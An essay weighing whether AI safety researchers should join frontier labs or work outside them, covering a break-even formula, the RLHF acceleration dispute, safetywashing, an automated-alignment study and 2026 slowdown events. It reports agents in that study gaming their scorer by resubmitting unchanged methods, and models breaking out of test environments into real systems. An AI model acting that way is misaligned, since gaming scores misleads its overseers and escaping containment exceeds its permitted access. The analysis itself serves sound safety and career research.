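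It isn't obvious whether a researcher would add more, compared with the runner-up for the job, inside a lab or outside one. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* discusses people such as charity staff, whose runner-up probably had much the same values and skills. A small organization that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe may well attract candidates like that. A lab may have to choose between a worried candidate and one who mainly wants to work on impressive models. A reader of *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* raised this possibility, asking its author whether labs ought to hire less capable or less worried people for safety roles. The author answered that the post was about what individuals should do, and that idealistic, talented people should reconsider putting their careers into such a company.

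The formula partly supports the reader's point. In the most favorable case for the lab job, the runner-up would speed up capabilities just as much and do no useful safety research. The harm from acceleration then drops out of the formula, because it would occur anyway, and b remains 10. The break-even ratio falls to 4 / (10 − 2) = 0.5, a share of 33 percent. A should still work outside, by 1.4 to 1.0, because acceleration was not her only reason for staying out.

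Taking a lab job also affects where the runner-up works. In the simplest case, two researchers are the only candidates for two posts, one in a lab and one outside, and whoever doesn't get the lab post takes the other. If they are equally good at both jobs, it makes no difference who goes where, whatever either of them believes about alignment. If their talents differ, they should divide the posts by comparative advantage. In practice, some posts stay empty and rejected candidates sometimes leave the field. A researcher's belief about alignment matters to her choice to the extent that taking the lab job adds a person to the labs and removes one from outside, rather than changing who fills which post.

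### Trying the job and leaving

A researcher can take a lab job and leave it later. Carlsmith wrote that he was not confident Anthropic was the best place for him, only that it was plausible enough to be worth getting "more direct data" on. He hoped that if joining turned out to be a mistake, he would admit it and leave. *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* similarly argues that newcomers can't know in advance whether they will be among the few most productive people in the field, but can find out once they are in it and switch careers if they are not.

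Trying the lab can be right even when the formula favors the outside job. Suppose a mild pessimist gives workable worlds a 40 percent chance and near-hopeless ones 60 percent. With the original numbers, the lab job is worth 2.4 and the outside job 3.2. But suppose she doesn't know whether she is suited to lab research, and her b is equally likely to be 18 or 2, which still averages 10. The lab job is then worth 5.6 if b is 18 and does a net harm of 0.8 if b is 2.

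If these figures are totals for five years' work, spread evenly, and one year in the lab is enough to learn whether the work suits her, the trial year is worth a fifth of 2.4, or about 0.5. She then takes the better job for the other four years. Over a full five years, that job would be worth 5.6 or 3.2 with equal chances, an average of 4.4, so four years of it are worth about 3.5. Trying the lab first is therefore worth 4.0, compared with 3.2 for going straight to the outside job. The gain comes from being able to leave the lab if the work doesn't suit her.

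The plan's value also depends on whether she would leave if the news is bad. If she would stay either way, the plan is worth only 2.4. With these numbers, trying the lab is worthwhile only if she is more likely than not to leave a job that doesn't suit her.

Several things could make her less likely to leave a lab, or worse off if she does. 80,000 Hours notes that lab pay often rewards people for staying longer, at least in the first few years, and it recommends the labs mainly to people who are financially and psychologically ready to quit. It also thinks employers that prize independence, such as governments and outside evaluators, might worry about a former lab employee, especially one who still owns part of the company. But it also considers frontier labs among the best places to gain skills and contacts, which might make her later work outside the lab better than if she had never joined.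 It thinks these gains can matter more early in her career than the good she does in the job itself. They could make the lab the better choice even for someone whose workable share is below the break-even point, but only if she later uses the skills where they do more good.

### Does the estimate determine the choice?

Step 5 of the argument is correct in a narrow sense. Once a single researcher has settled on values for b, c and g, there is at most one workable share at which she should change her answer, and she can't tell from her risk estimate alone which side of it she is on.

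The same threshold doesn't apply to everyone. Two researchers with the same workable share can rightly choose differently because one is better with legislators, has more hope of restraint, or would be harder to replace at the lab.

For people near the break-even point, the estimate matters little. Someone who divides her probability equally between workable and near-hopeless worlds gets 3.5 inside and 3.0 outside, and being slightly better suited to the outside job would reverse the order. If talents and opportunities were unrelated to beliefs and all researchers followed the formula, those inside the labs would still, on average, give workable worlds a larger share of their probability than those outside. But there would be many exceptions in both directions, and they wouldn't have to be mistakes.

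## What does safety research inside a lab add to safety, and what to capabilities?

The break-even formula used invented numbers, which assumed that in workable worlds a safety researcher at a lab does ten times as much good as she does harm through acceleration. Nobody knows the true figures, but there is some evidence about how much being at a lab helps her research, and people have argued for years about how much that research advances the lab's capabilities.

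### What a lab offers

A lab's own researchers can test a model before its release and work on unfinished versions that outsiders never see. Anthropic gives several reasons why this access matters for safety. Some of the most serious problems may arise only in systems close to human ability. Some methods work only with a capable model, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge the answer. Methods may also behave differently as models grow, so researchers have to keep checking them on the largest ones.

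Labs have a lot of computing power too, but they don't have to share it with their safety staff. OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on how to align systems much smarter than people. In spring 2024 several of the team's senior members resigned, citing a lack of support. According to 80,000 Hours, the team had reportedly not received the promised share. OpenAI then dissolved the team. A researcher with an offer from a lab therefore has reason to ask how much computing power the team she would join has actually been able to use.

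Her method is also more likely to be used if she works at a lab. Anthropic thinks safety research needs an organization that knows how to quickly build the results into real systems. A reader of Rogero's advice against lab jobs argued similarly that outside work is wasted if nobody inside the labs can apply it. Rogero replied that the labs' capabilities staff could probably follow a flawless published manual on their own. Perhaps they could, but current alignment research is nowhere near a manual. Someone has to find out whether a result from a small public model holds for the lab's own model, and then persuade the people training that model to act on it.

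### A study that partly needed a lab

An Anthropic study from August 2026 gives some idea of how much access is worth. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents can do some alignment work. They chose ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, giving in to a user's false belief, and obeying a disguised harmful request. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train the behavior out of a small model. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and received a score, repeating this for up to 48 hours. A separate program scored the methods on three to five benchmarks whose questions the agents could not see, and disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

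For all ten behaviors, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents did not know about. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers with an average of two and a half years in the field. These ideas covered seven of the ten behaviors, and for all seven the agents found a better method, after about six hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so was inflated by luck.

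Outsiders could have done most of this. Anyone can download the small models, and Claude Opus 4.8 is a released product. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 per behavior, plus processor rental. Chen and colleagues have also published their code and benchmarks, so other groups can repeat the work.

One experiment did need a lab. A different model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried to correct all ten behaviors at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 sets of training data. After training on the best set, which had only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of its behavior, compared with 72 percent for the released model. An outside group would have had no such early version. The closest substitute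 was a large open model, and Chen and colleagues ran similar week-long tests on two of those, the larger with 72 billion parameters. Lab access let them check the approach on the kind of system that worries people, but they didn't need it to develop the approach or to show that it works on smaller models.

Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, but starting the agents from a human idea did not improve the agents' results. If this holds up, a researcher whose main skill is inventing fixes for well-understood failures has a smaller b than she would have a few years ago, whether she works inside or outside a lab.

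But the agents had clear scores to aim at, and much of alignment has none. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research includes important tasks whose results are hard to check. People and agents could miss the same systematic errors in such work, and a lab might then be wrongly confident that its next model is aligned. Even where the scores were clear, Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier result. A person may still add a lot by noticing a new kind of failure, designing a test for it, or finding the flaw in a convincing argument. New failures tend to appear in the newest models, so early access probably matters more for this work than it did for most of the study.

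### How safety work could speed up capabilities

Rogero expects most safety work at the labs to enable or excuse further scaling, but he credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with landmark safety studies and is glad the studies exist. He objects that the labs put far more effort into making AI more powerful and will use safety results for that purpose wherever they can. For example, research on how a model works inside could suggest ways to build a more efficient one, and developers can use a test for dangerous abilities as a target for improvement.

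The automated researchers' method could easily be used to improve capabilities, since the agents' cycle of proposing, training and scoring could presumably run on benchmarks for programming as well as for deception. Chen and colleagues themselves worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, partly because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. But a lab that wanted agents to improve its models' programming would be unlikely to need a safety team to suggest the idea.

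Safety work can also save other people's time. If an agent can do in 60 hours what used to occupy a group of engineers, the lab's managers can move those engineers to harder safety problems or to its next model. The saving could be large even if no safety researcher ever works on capabilities. Safety work could plausibly accelerate capabilities this way, but the study did not track how anyone spent their time.

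Whether safety work enables scaling depends on what the lab would do without it. If a model's bad behavior would stop the lab from releasing it, a researcher who corrects the behavior removes an obstacle. If the lab would release the model anyway, her work improves the model without changing the release date much. Rogero himself thinks Anthropic would be unable to delay for long even if its alignment researchers advised against training the next model, which makes it harder to believe that the company's scaling depends on their approval. Their work could still speed up scaling by making the models more useful and so increasing revenue.

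Carlsmith thinks some parts of the AI safety community have been too "fastidious" about safety work that might accelerate capabilities. He says this in a footnote that doesn't name Rogero or give an estimate, and he adds that there are arguments on both sides. He thinks the worry has some basis, since he believes Anthropic's researchers have played a meaningful part in accelerating capabilities in the past. Whether the community has been too fastidious depends on how much such work accelerates capabilities, and human feedback training is one of the few cases where people have tried to estimate this.

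### The dispute over human feedback

In late January 2023, Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* defended his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI had used the method to train ChatGPT, which by one estimate had about 100 million monthly users that month, two months after its launch. Christiano thinks it is hard to make progress on the deeper problems of alignment until somebody has the basic solution running and can see how it fails. A model that learns from people's ratings may learn to do things that only look good to the raters, and researchers can now produce and study realistic examples of this. More ambitious methods such as debate also use much of the same machinery.

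On the method's effect on capabilities, Christiano argues that others would have developed it once it became commercially important, and that simpler techniques, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well in the meantime. In what he called a wild guess, he put himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI in that period, though not among the top ten, and thought he might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

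One critic, in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, put the damage much higher. The critic argued that training on human feedback was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had raised OpenAI's valuation and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. In the critic's view, these effects together advanced capabilities as much as $10 billion of investment would have. The critic doubted that others would soon have done the same, because the only other capabilities lab that had set up the method was Anthropic, where many of the same people now worked.

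Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He was willing to accept the $10 billion, since the critic was comparing it with a total of $200 to $500 billion a year. He estimated that this increase of 2 to 5 percent would bring forward AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) by one or two weeks. He guessed that the ChatGPT release as a whole would bring it forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, reasoning that much of the new money would go directly towards AGI and that there was some chance the race would make a huge difference.

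The two ranges differ by a factor of between 2 and 16, and nobody measured any of these figures. If the harm an ordinary safety job does by accelerating capabilities is equally uncertain, the choice of job could depend on how large that harm really is. With the invented numbers in the break-even formula, eight times as much harm from acceleration would leave the lab job with no advantage even in workable worlds.

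The evidence about the method itself was messy. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that reviewers rated highest, and its successor, text-davinci-003, with reinforcement learning on a model of people's ratings. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. Another commenter had tried text-davinci-002 and ChatGPT and thought ChatGPT far better at conversation. The models may also have differed in their training data, so neither comparison isolates the effect of human feedback. The critic also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had apparently gone without this kind of training and behaved badly enough to look commercially unviable. But the critic was partly guessing about how Microsoft had trained it, and another commenter thought the company had simply done a poor job.

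Another reader argued that Christiano's work on human feedback training either made no difference, because others would have developed the method anyway, or did harm, because they wouldn't have. The reply was that most research has its effect by making something happen sooner, and that any harm still has to be compared with the benefits. This is right, but it also limits the defense that the method was inevitable. If the method arrived a year early, safety researchers gained a year to study its failures and companies gained a year to sell products built with it. Both gains are smaller the sooner others would have developed it.

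People also disagree about how much harm a lost week does. Christiano thinks a lost week mattered little in 2018, when few people were working to reduce the risk. By the same reasoning, it does more harm now, because many more people are doing that work. Christiano also expects a slowdown to lead to faster progress later, as companies discover what they have been missing and spend more to catch up. He thinks this cancels most of the benefit of a delay. 80,000 Hours takes a similar possibility seriously, because the world's supply of computing power can keep growing while research on models slows down. It notes that OpenAI has used this kind of argument to defend developing AI quickly, but that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, weakened the argument by pursuing large ventures to supply more computing power.

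### A category for work that does both

Anthropic divides its research into capabilities, "alignment capabilities" and alignment science. Alignment capabilities research develops ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless, and includes human feedback training. Alignment science tests whether those methods work, for example by studying what happens inside a model or by trying to provoke bad behavior. Anthropic compares the two to a blue team that builds defenses and a red team that attacks them.

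Anthropic insists that human feedback training was safety research even though it makes money. Several of its later projects, including automated searches for harmful behavior, would not have been possible without it, and a more honest model can help more with alignment research. Anthropic also hopes that if alignment work makes models more valuable, developers will have a reason to invest more in that work. But more valuable models also give developers a reason to invest in building the next ones, which is how critics fear alignment work could cause harm.

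The categories help a researcher choose between teams more than they help settle the dispute. Anthropic expects alignment capabilities work to matter most if safety is quite tractable, and alignment science to matter more if the problem is harder. A researcher who is only moderately hopeful, but still prefers a lab to the alternatives, therefore has some reason to join a team that looks for failures. She would probably also speed up the company's products less there, although the lab can use her findings to fix them.

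Labs can reduce some of the harm by choosing what to release. Anthropic generally does not publish its capabilities research. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and offered it to the public after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Decisions like these slow the spread of capabilities to competitors, but a lab can still use alignment research to improve its own models.

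### Safety research as reputation

Rogero also complains that safety work gives labs an excuse. A company with a respected safety team may find it easier to recruit idealistic people, reassure customers and persuade legislators that it can be trusted to regulate itself. Carlsmith worried that his move to Anthropic would suggest more approval of the company than he felt and lead people to trust it too much. This was partly why he published his reservations, including his view that the company has a serious chance of causing, or playing an important role in, human extinction or disempowerment. He also accepted that he was adding to a possibly unhealthy concentration of safety talent there. Few new employees are well known enough for the public to notice where they work, so most probably affect public trust in a lab much less.

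A lab's reputation can also help regulation. 80,000 Hours believes that AI companies were instrumental in bringing about the US executive order on safe AI. It also thinks that Anthropic's 2023 policy of tying further scaling to safety measures influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones. But it is uneasy about companies helping to write the rules for themselves and their competitors. These claims rest on argument and impression, and it would be very difficult to measure one safety team's effect on a legislator's views.

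One part of the problem, whether a lab could present a more capable model as a safer one, is easier to measure. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing*. They gave 26 chat models of the time 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They then combined the results into a single capabilities score, chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, and it captured 71 percent. Finally, they checked how closely the models' ranking on various safety benchmarks followed their ranking on this score. A correlation of 100 percent would mean identical rankings, and a negative one means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

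| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understanding long passages, for research on supervising very capable AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | recognizing everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers in conversation that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33% |
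| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harmful and power-seeking acts in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. The first four safety benchmarks therefore measured much the same thing as an ordinary capabilities test, and a lab could raise its scores on them just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting progress in capabilities as progress in safety, whether or not anyone means to mislead.

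These correlations support the complaint about excuses better than the complaint about enabling. Ren and colleagues compared finished models, so they measured how closely safety scores correlate with capability, not whether safety research makes models more capable. More capable models did worse on the measures in the last two rows, which is encouraging for a safety researcher in one respect. Scaling alone was not going to solve those problems, so someone working on them could contribute something the lab would not get from a larger model.

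Some later work separates the two more carefully. In 2025 Ren and others published MASK, a benchmark for deception, which depends on whether a model says what it believes and not only on how much it knows. In the August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues reduced both deception and sycophancy in models that mostly kept their general abilities, so they measured an improvement in safety that did not come from greater capability. However, their check rejected methods that made a model less capable but let through any that made it more capable. It also could not detect commercial effects. A model that resists hidden instructions in a web page is easier to sell as an assistant, even if it is no better at mathematics.

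### Which jobs speed things up most

How much a job at a frontier lab speeds up AI progress depends heavily on the role. 80,000 Hours thinks the overwhelming majority of roles at these labs, including sales and recruitment, speed up progress towards very powerful AI because they help the company succeed. It makes an exception for jobs aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risks, which it expects to speed up progress less than most jobs do and in some cases to slow it down.

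| Work | How it could speed up capabilities | What 80,000 Hours thinks |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and scaling | produces larger models trained on more data | probably contributes most to acceleration |
| Products and applications | brings in revenue and investment | less direct, but pays for faster research later |
| Alignment | makes models more useful | often lowers risk overall, though which research does so is very controversial |
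| Evaluation | can give developers a target to improve on | a lab can do good by designing tests for danger and warning others |
| Security | makes the company a safer supplier | probably good however responsible the company is |
| Policy | can weaken regulation as well as support it | often useful, but with a conflict of interest |

As of September 2026, the guide had last been substantially updated in August 2024. It reports that work done after pretraining, such as fine-tuning, is generally seen as less likely to contribute directly to acceleration, a judgement that may be out of date. Since that update, labs have made large gains in reasoning by using reinforcement learning after pretraining. An alignment researcher who improves the methods or tools for this kind of training could now accelerate capabilities more than the guide suggests.

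The rankings are expert opinion. 80,000 Hours ran three surveys of people it regards as experts, one about whether to take roles that advance capabilities and two follow-ups, but it does not report how many held each view. One respondent estimated that one more person would add only 1 part in 6,000 to the field, since about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. The respondent concluded that a worried person could take a capabilities job to learn from it, and that the good they later did for safety would outweigh the job's harm. 80,000 Hours sees some merit in this argument but is wary of it, because people can use the same reasoning to justify unethical actions.

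Estimating by headcount also assumes that everyone contributes the average amount. One part in 6,000 is less than 0.02 percent, while Christiano guessed that he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent, at least ten times as much. Someone good enough to get a research job at a frontier lab is probably well above the average conference author. The same ability should make her safety work more valuable, so the fact that she would accelerate progress more doesn't by itself mean she should stay away.

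As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours suggests avoiding work whose primary effect is to accelerate AI progress, but it doesn't think the rule settles every case. A new employee's job may also change. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging people who applied for risk-reducing roles to try out for other roles instead, and it advises employees to notice if their work changes and to act on it. When a researcher estimates the harm she would do by accelerating progress, she should therefore consider both the job in the offer and the work the lab is likely to give her in a year or two.

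## What must a pessimist believe for work outside the labs to be worth more?

Believing that alignment is nearly hopeless doesn't by itself give a researcher a reason to choose a policy job over a lab job. If catastrophe is coming whatever anyone does, speeding up capabilities changes its date but not its probability. Neither job then improves the chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is why the break-even workable share fell to zero when no one's actions affected the outcome in near-hopeless worlds.

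To prefer the policy job, a pessimist has to believe that capability restraint could work, meaning that governments or companies could slow or halt frontier AI for long enough to matter, and that her own work could make this more likely. She also has to believe that she could do at least about as much for restraint outside a lab as inside one. People can hold either belief without the other. Apart from restraint, she may also object to an earlier catastrophe because it would leave people less time to live.

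### What an earlier date would cost people alive now

If a catastrophe kills the little over 8 billion people alive today an hour sooner, they lose more than 900,000 years of life in total. Suppose they would otherwise have 40 years left on average, or about 350,000 hours each. Taking an hour from everybody then loses as much expected life as a 1 in 350,000 chance of killing everybody now, which is about 3 in a million.

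One 80,000 Hours respondent thought one more person would add 1 part in 6,000 to the field, which allows a very rough guess at one researcher's effect. Somebody who added that much for five years would bring the catastrophe forward by about 7 hours. A safety researcher who sped things up a tenth as much would bring it forward by about 44 minutes, which is equivalent to a 2 in a million chance of extinction. The invented numbers in the break-even formula also put the total harm from her speeding things up in near-hopeless worlds at 2 in a million, so lost time alone could account for all of it.

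This conversion counts only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, so someone who values them will think it far worse than the loss of 8 billion lives. If she thinks the future could hold a thousand times as much life as people now have left, the same 44 minutes is equivalent to only a 2 in a billion chance of extinction. So a pessimist with no hope of restraint has a stronger reason to avoid the labs if she cares mostly about people alive today.

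The lost time is a reason to stay out of a lab, but not to do safety work elsewhere, since a researcher could avoid shortening people's lives just as well in a job unrelated to AI. The time is a pure loss only if AI ends in catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), recalls that he joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would eventually do more than anything else to speed up medical research. If alignment succeeds, getting advanced AI sooner could bring treatments to people who would otherwise die waiting for them.

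### Hope for restraint is not enough

Suppose that in near-hopeless worlds a researcher could raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by r by promoting restraint from inside a lab. The lab job is then worth r − cH, where cH is the harm from acceleration, and the outside job is worth gH. As before, cH is 2 and gH is 4, in chances per million. If r is 1, the lab job does a net harm of 1 in a million and she should work outside. If r is 8, the lab job is worth 6 and she should work inside, even though she puts all her hope in restraint and none in alignment. If her work would do equal good in both places, the harm from acceleration would make the outside job better.

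The pessimist doesn't have to think restraint is likely. As with alignment, one more person's work matters most when the outcome is in doubt. Suppose a global halt has a 2 percent chance of success and technical alignment a 0.1 percent chance. On the logistic curve, the same small push adds about 20 times as much to the halt's chance of success as to alignment's. But an experienced alignment researcher may have a much smaller effect in politics, where her training counts for less.

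### Why MIRI turned to policy

MIRI, the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, lost hope in alignment some years before it turned to policy. Its strategy update for 2024 quotes Nate Soares, then MIRI's leader, writing in December 2020 that a research push begun in 2017 had largely failed. Late in 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone. MIRI still spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, supporting research on a smaller scale and publishing its view of the situation. Until shortly before the update, it had much more hope in some kind of technical solution than in an international agreement, despite slow technical progress.

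According to its update, MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 because it had even less hope than before that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and more hope in communication. After the release of ChatGPT, the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide moratorium was the most-read piece on *Time* magazine's website for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a forum in the US Senate, the majority leader opened by asking everyone for their P(doom).

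This history supports the claim that pessimism about alignment is not enough to favor work outside the labs. MIRI was already very pessimistic in 2021 but moved its main effort to policy only when it saw some chance of political success. It still thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. One staff member disagreed with the change, arguing in a footnote that MIRI's comparative advantage was still research. They expected more in the next one to three years from influencing decision makers at the labs, and from building scientific agreement about the risk, than from regulation.

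MIRI wants the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It plans to persuade policymakers, the advisers they trust and the voters they answer to. In its communications strategy, MIRI predicts that governments will pass and enforce strong enough laws only if policymakers truly understand that misaligned AI would kill everyone, their own children included. It therefore speaks bluntly and leaves compromise to other groups. Meanwhile, it makes the smaller request that governments and labs prepare an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI development if they later decide to.

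Much of this work needs technical people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted for MIRI, sets out terms that would halt dangerous advances in capabilities but leave people free to use today's safe AI applications. Scher's talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), described an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict some research. He drew on the history of arms control and acknowledged that inspectors would have trouble telling harmless AI work from dangerous work. A machine-learning researcher could help with that problem without working at a lab.

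It is hard to tell how well the plan is working. MIRI (2025) reported that several members of Congress had said its book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a valuable effect on their thinking, and that its chief executive had testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. MIRI was describing its own influence, and it added that it remained to be seen how much action would follow. One reader of the strategy update had predicted that MIRI would fail to gain much political influence but succeed in putting people off technical research.

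MIRI had about seven full-time communications staff at the end of 2025 and was unsure, partly because of money, whether to hire one or two more or many more. Its fundraiser that winter brought in just over $1.8 million against a $6 million target. A pessimist convinced by MIRI's case may therefore find few jobs on offer. If she would only displace an equally good applicant, gH is small for her, however valuable the work is.

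### Rogero and Carlsmith on restraint

Rogero's advice never to work at a frontier lab relies on both beliefs. He says it is a mistake to dismiss a global halt as intractable, because many policymakers are privately worried, most Americans support regulating AI, and a crisis can change policy quickly. He considers policy and technical governance the most urgent and neglected problems, and wants people to prepare concrete proposals before the opportunity comes. These are good reasons to think a halt is possible, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is or how much one more person would help.

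Rogero also thinks insiders can do very little to promote restraint. In his view, nobody who joins a lab now will be able to slow the development of superhuman AI, because that would mean pushing a whole organization against its financial incentives. A newcomer who plans to sound the alarm may never learn the most important secrets, which he expects labs to reserve for senior staff. She could probably sound the alarm only once, since the company would keep her away from sensitive research afterwards, so she might wait too long for clearer evidence.

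Carlsmith agrees with much of this. He thinks no company should build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists understand much better how to do it safely, and he supports restraint to prevent that. But he doesn't think safety researchers should work on restraint alone, because in most versions of the plan somebody has to use the pause to learn how to make advanced AI safe. Some people want a pause so long that this would hardly matter, but he wouldn't rely entirely on their succeeding.

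In a world that looks nearly hopeless, alignment fails because researchers run out of time, and a long pause would give them more. If there were a 10 percent chance of such a pause, and a researcher's results would then add 10 in a million to the chance of success, her work would raise the overall chance of success by 1 in a million. So a pessimist who becomes more hopeful about a pause should also value some technical research more, though she might be able to do it outside a lab.

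According to MIRI's strategy update, Yudkowsky and Soares think people should not be attempting alignment at all at their present level of intelligence. They would instead use the time to enhance human intelligence, for example by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. A reader objected that this technology is probably many decades away. If so, the plan depends on governments enforcing a pause for decades, through many changes of leadership.

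Carlsmith also doubts that outsiders are always better placed to bring about restraint. Besides sharing evidence and backing regulation, a lab can set an example in how it tests its models, and its warnings may be more convincing because it knows the technology and would lose money from a halt. But he is wary of counting on Anthropic to do such things when they would seriously hurt its business. A halt would hurt it a great deal, so his argument gives more reason to expect labs to help with moderate restraint than with the halt MIRI wants.

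### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI labs signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". MIRI's updates page later described the employees' call for a possible slowdown, and similar calls by the heads of AI companies, as part of a global conversation that had begun. By mid-August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, thought the race had more or less paused without a formal agreement between the companies. He pointed to a White House plan to vet the most advanced models before wide release, and mentioned a standards body to test such models, which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed and other AI leaders had endorsed.

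Frightening incidents had helped cause the change of mood. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, and both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. In September, Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies, including his own, to slow down their work, according to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI paused training its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*.

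Anthropic's own training delay became widely known on November 30, when Amodei published the second part of his essay. The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. But smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

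Outsiders cannot check how much the delay slowed Anthropic down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic had also told investors in October, before its stock-market listing, that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, and it kept releasing products all autumn. Tech Trenches still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement to investors would carry legal risk.

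The companies also began to propose ways of slowing down together. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that they could coordinate using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*). If every lab published its figures, each could see how fast the others were improving. On the day Amodei's second essay came out, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system could become.

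Amodei thinks only a law can make every company comply. According to UA.News, his proposals include a risk assessment before each new training run, independent evaluators working inside the companies, and a regulator with the power to stop the release of a model that is too dangerous. Such a law would be a moderate form of capability restraint. MIRI goes much further, and in its *April 2024 Newsletter* it hopes for agreements that would stop frontier development "for a very long time". In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's governance team considered several courses for the world and found an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in every one except building an off-switch and halting.

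Either kind of law would need government support, and the US president is against slowing down. In September, Donald Trump promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*). Four days earlier, his administration had announced a continuing dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The channel doesn't limit what either country may build, but any treaty would require the two governments to talk. In a memo updated in October, MIRI collects statements to show that China has signalled willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017.

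These events make some restraint look more achievable than it did when MIRI changed course. Heads of rival companies are publicly asking for limits, and at least two of the companies have delayed training. But these events are much weaker evidence that a halt lasting years is achievable, since every pause so far was voluntary, and each was either short or could end whenever the company chose. A pessimist who thinks a few extra months would help therefore has more reason for hope than one who thinks alignment needs decades.

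### Did insiders or outsiders slow things down?

Most of the slowing in 2026 came from inside the labs, through the letter, the essays, the pauses and the proposals for coordination, partly because only a company that trains frontier models can stop training them. But executives made most of these decisions, so a new member of a lab's safety team would not necessarily have had more influence than a new member of MIRI's staff. The letter is better evidence for someone choosing a job, since ordinary employees could sign it and it drew attention because the signatories worked at the labs.

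If Anthropic's six-week delay had set the whole field back by six weeks, it would have offset the time lost through about 1,400 safety researchers, at 44 minutes each. An insider who deserved even a small share of the credit for the delay could then have gained more time than she lost. The actual effect on the field was probably much smaller, because rivals kept working and Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

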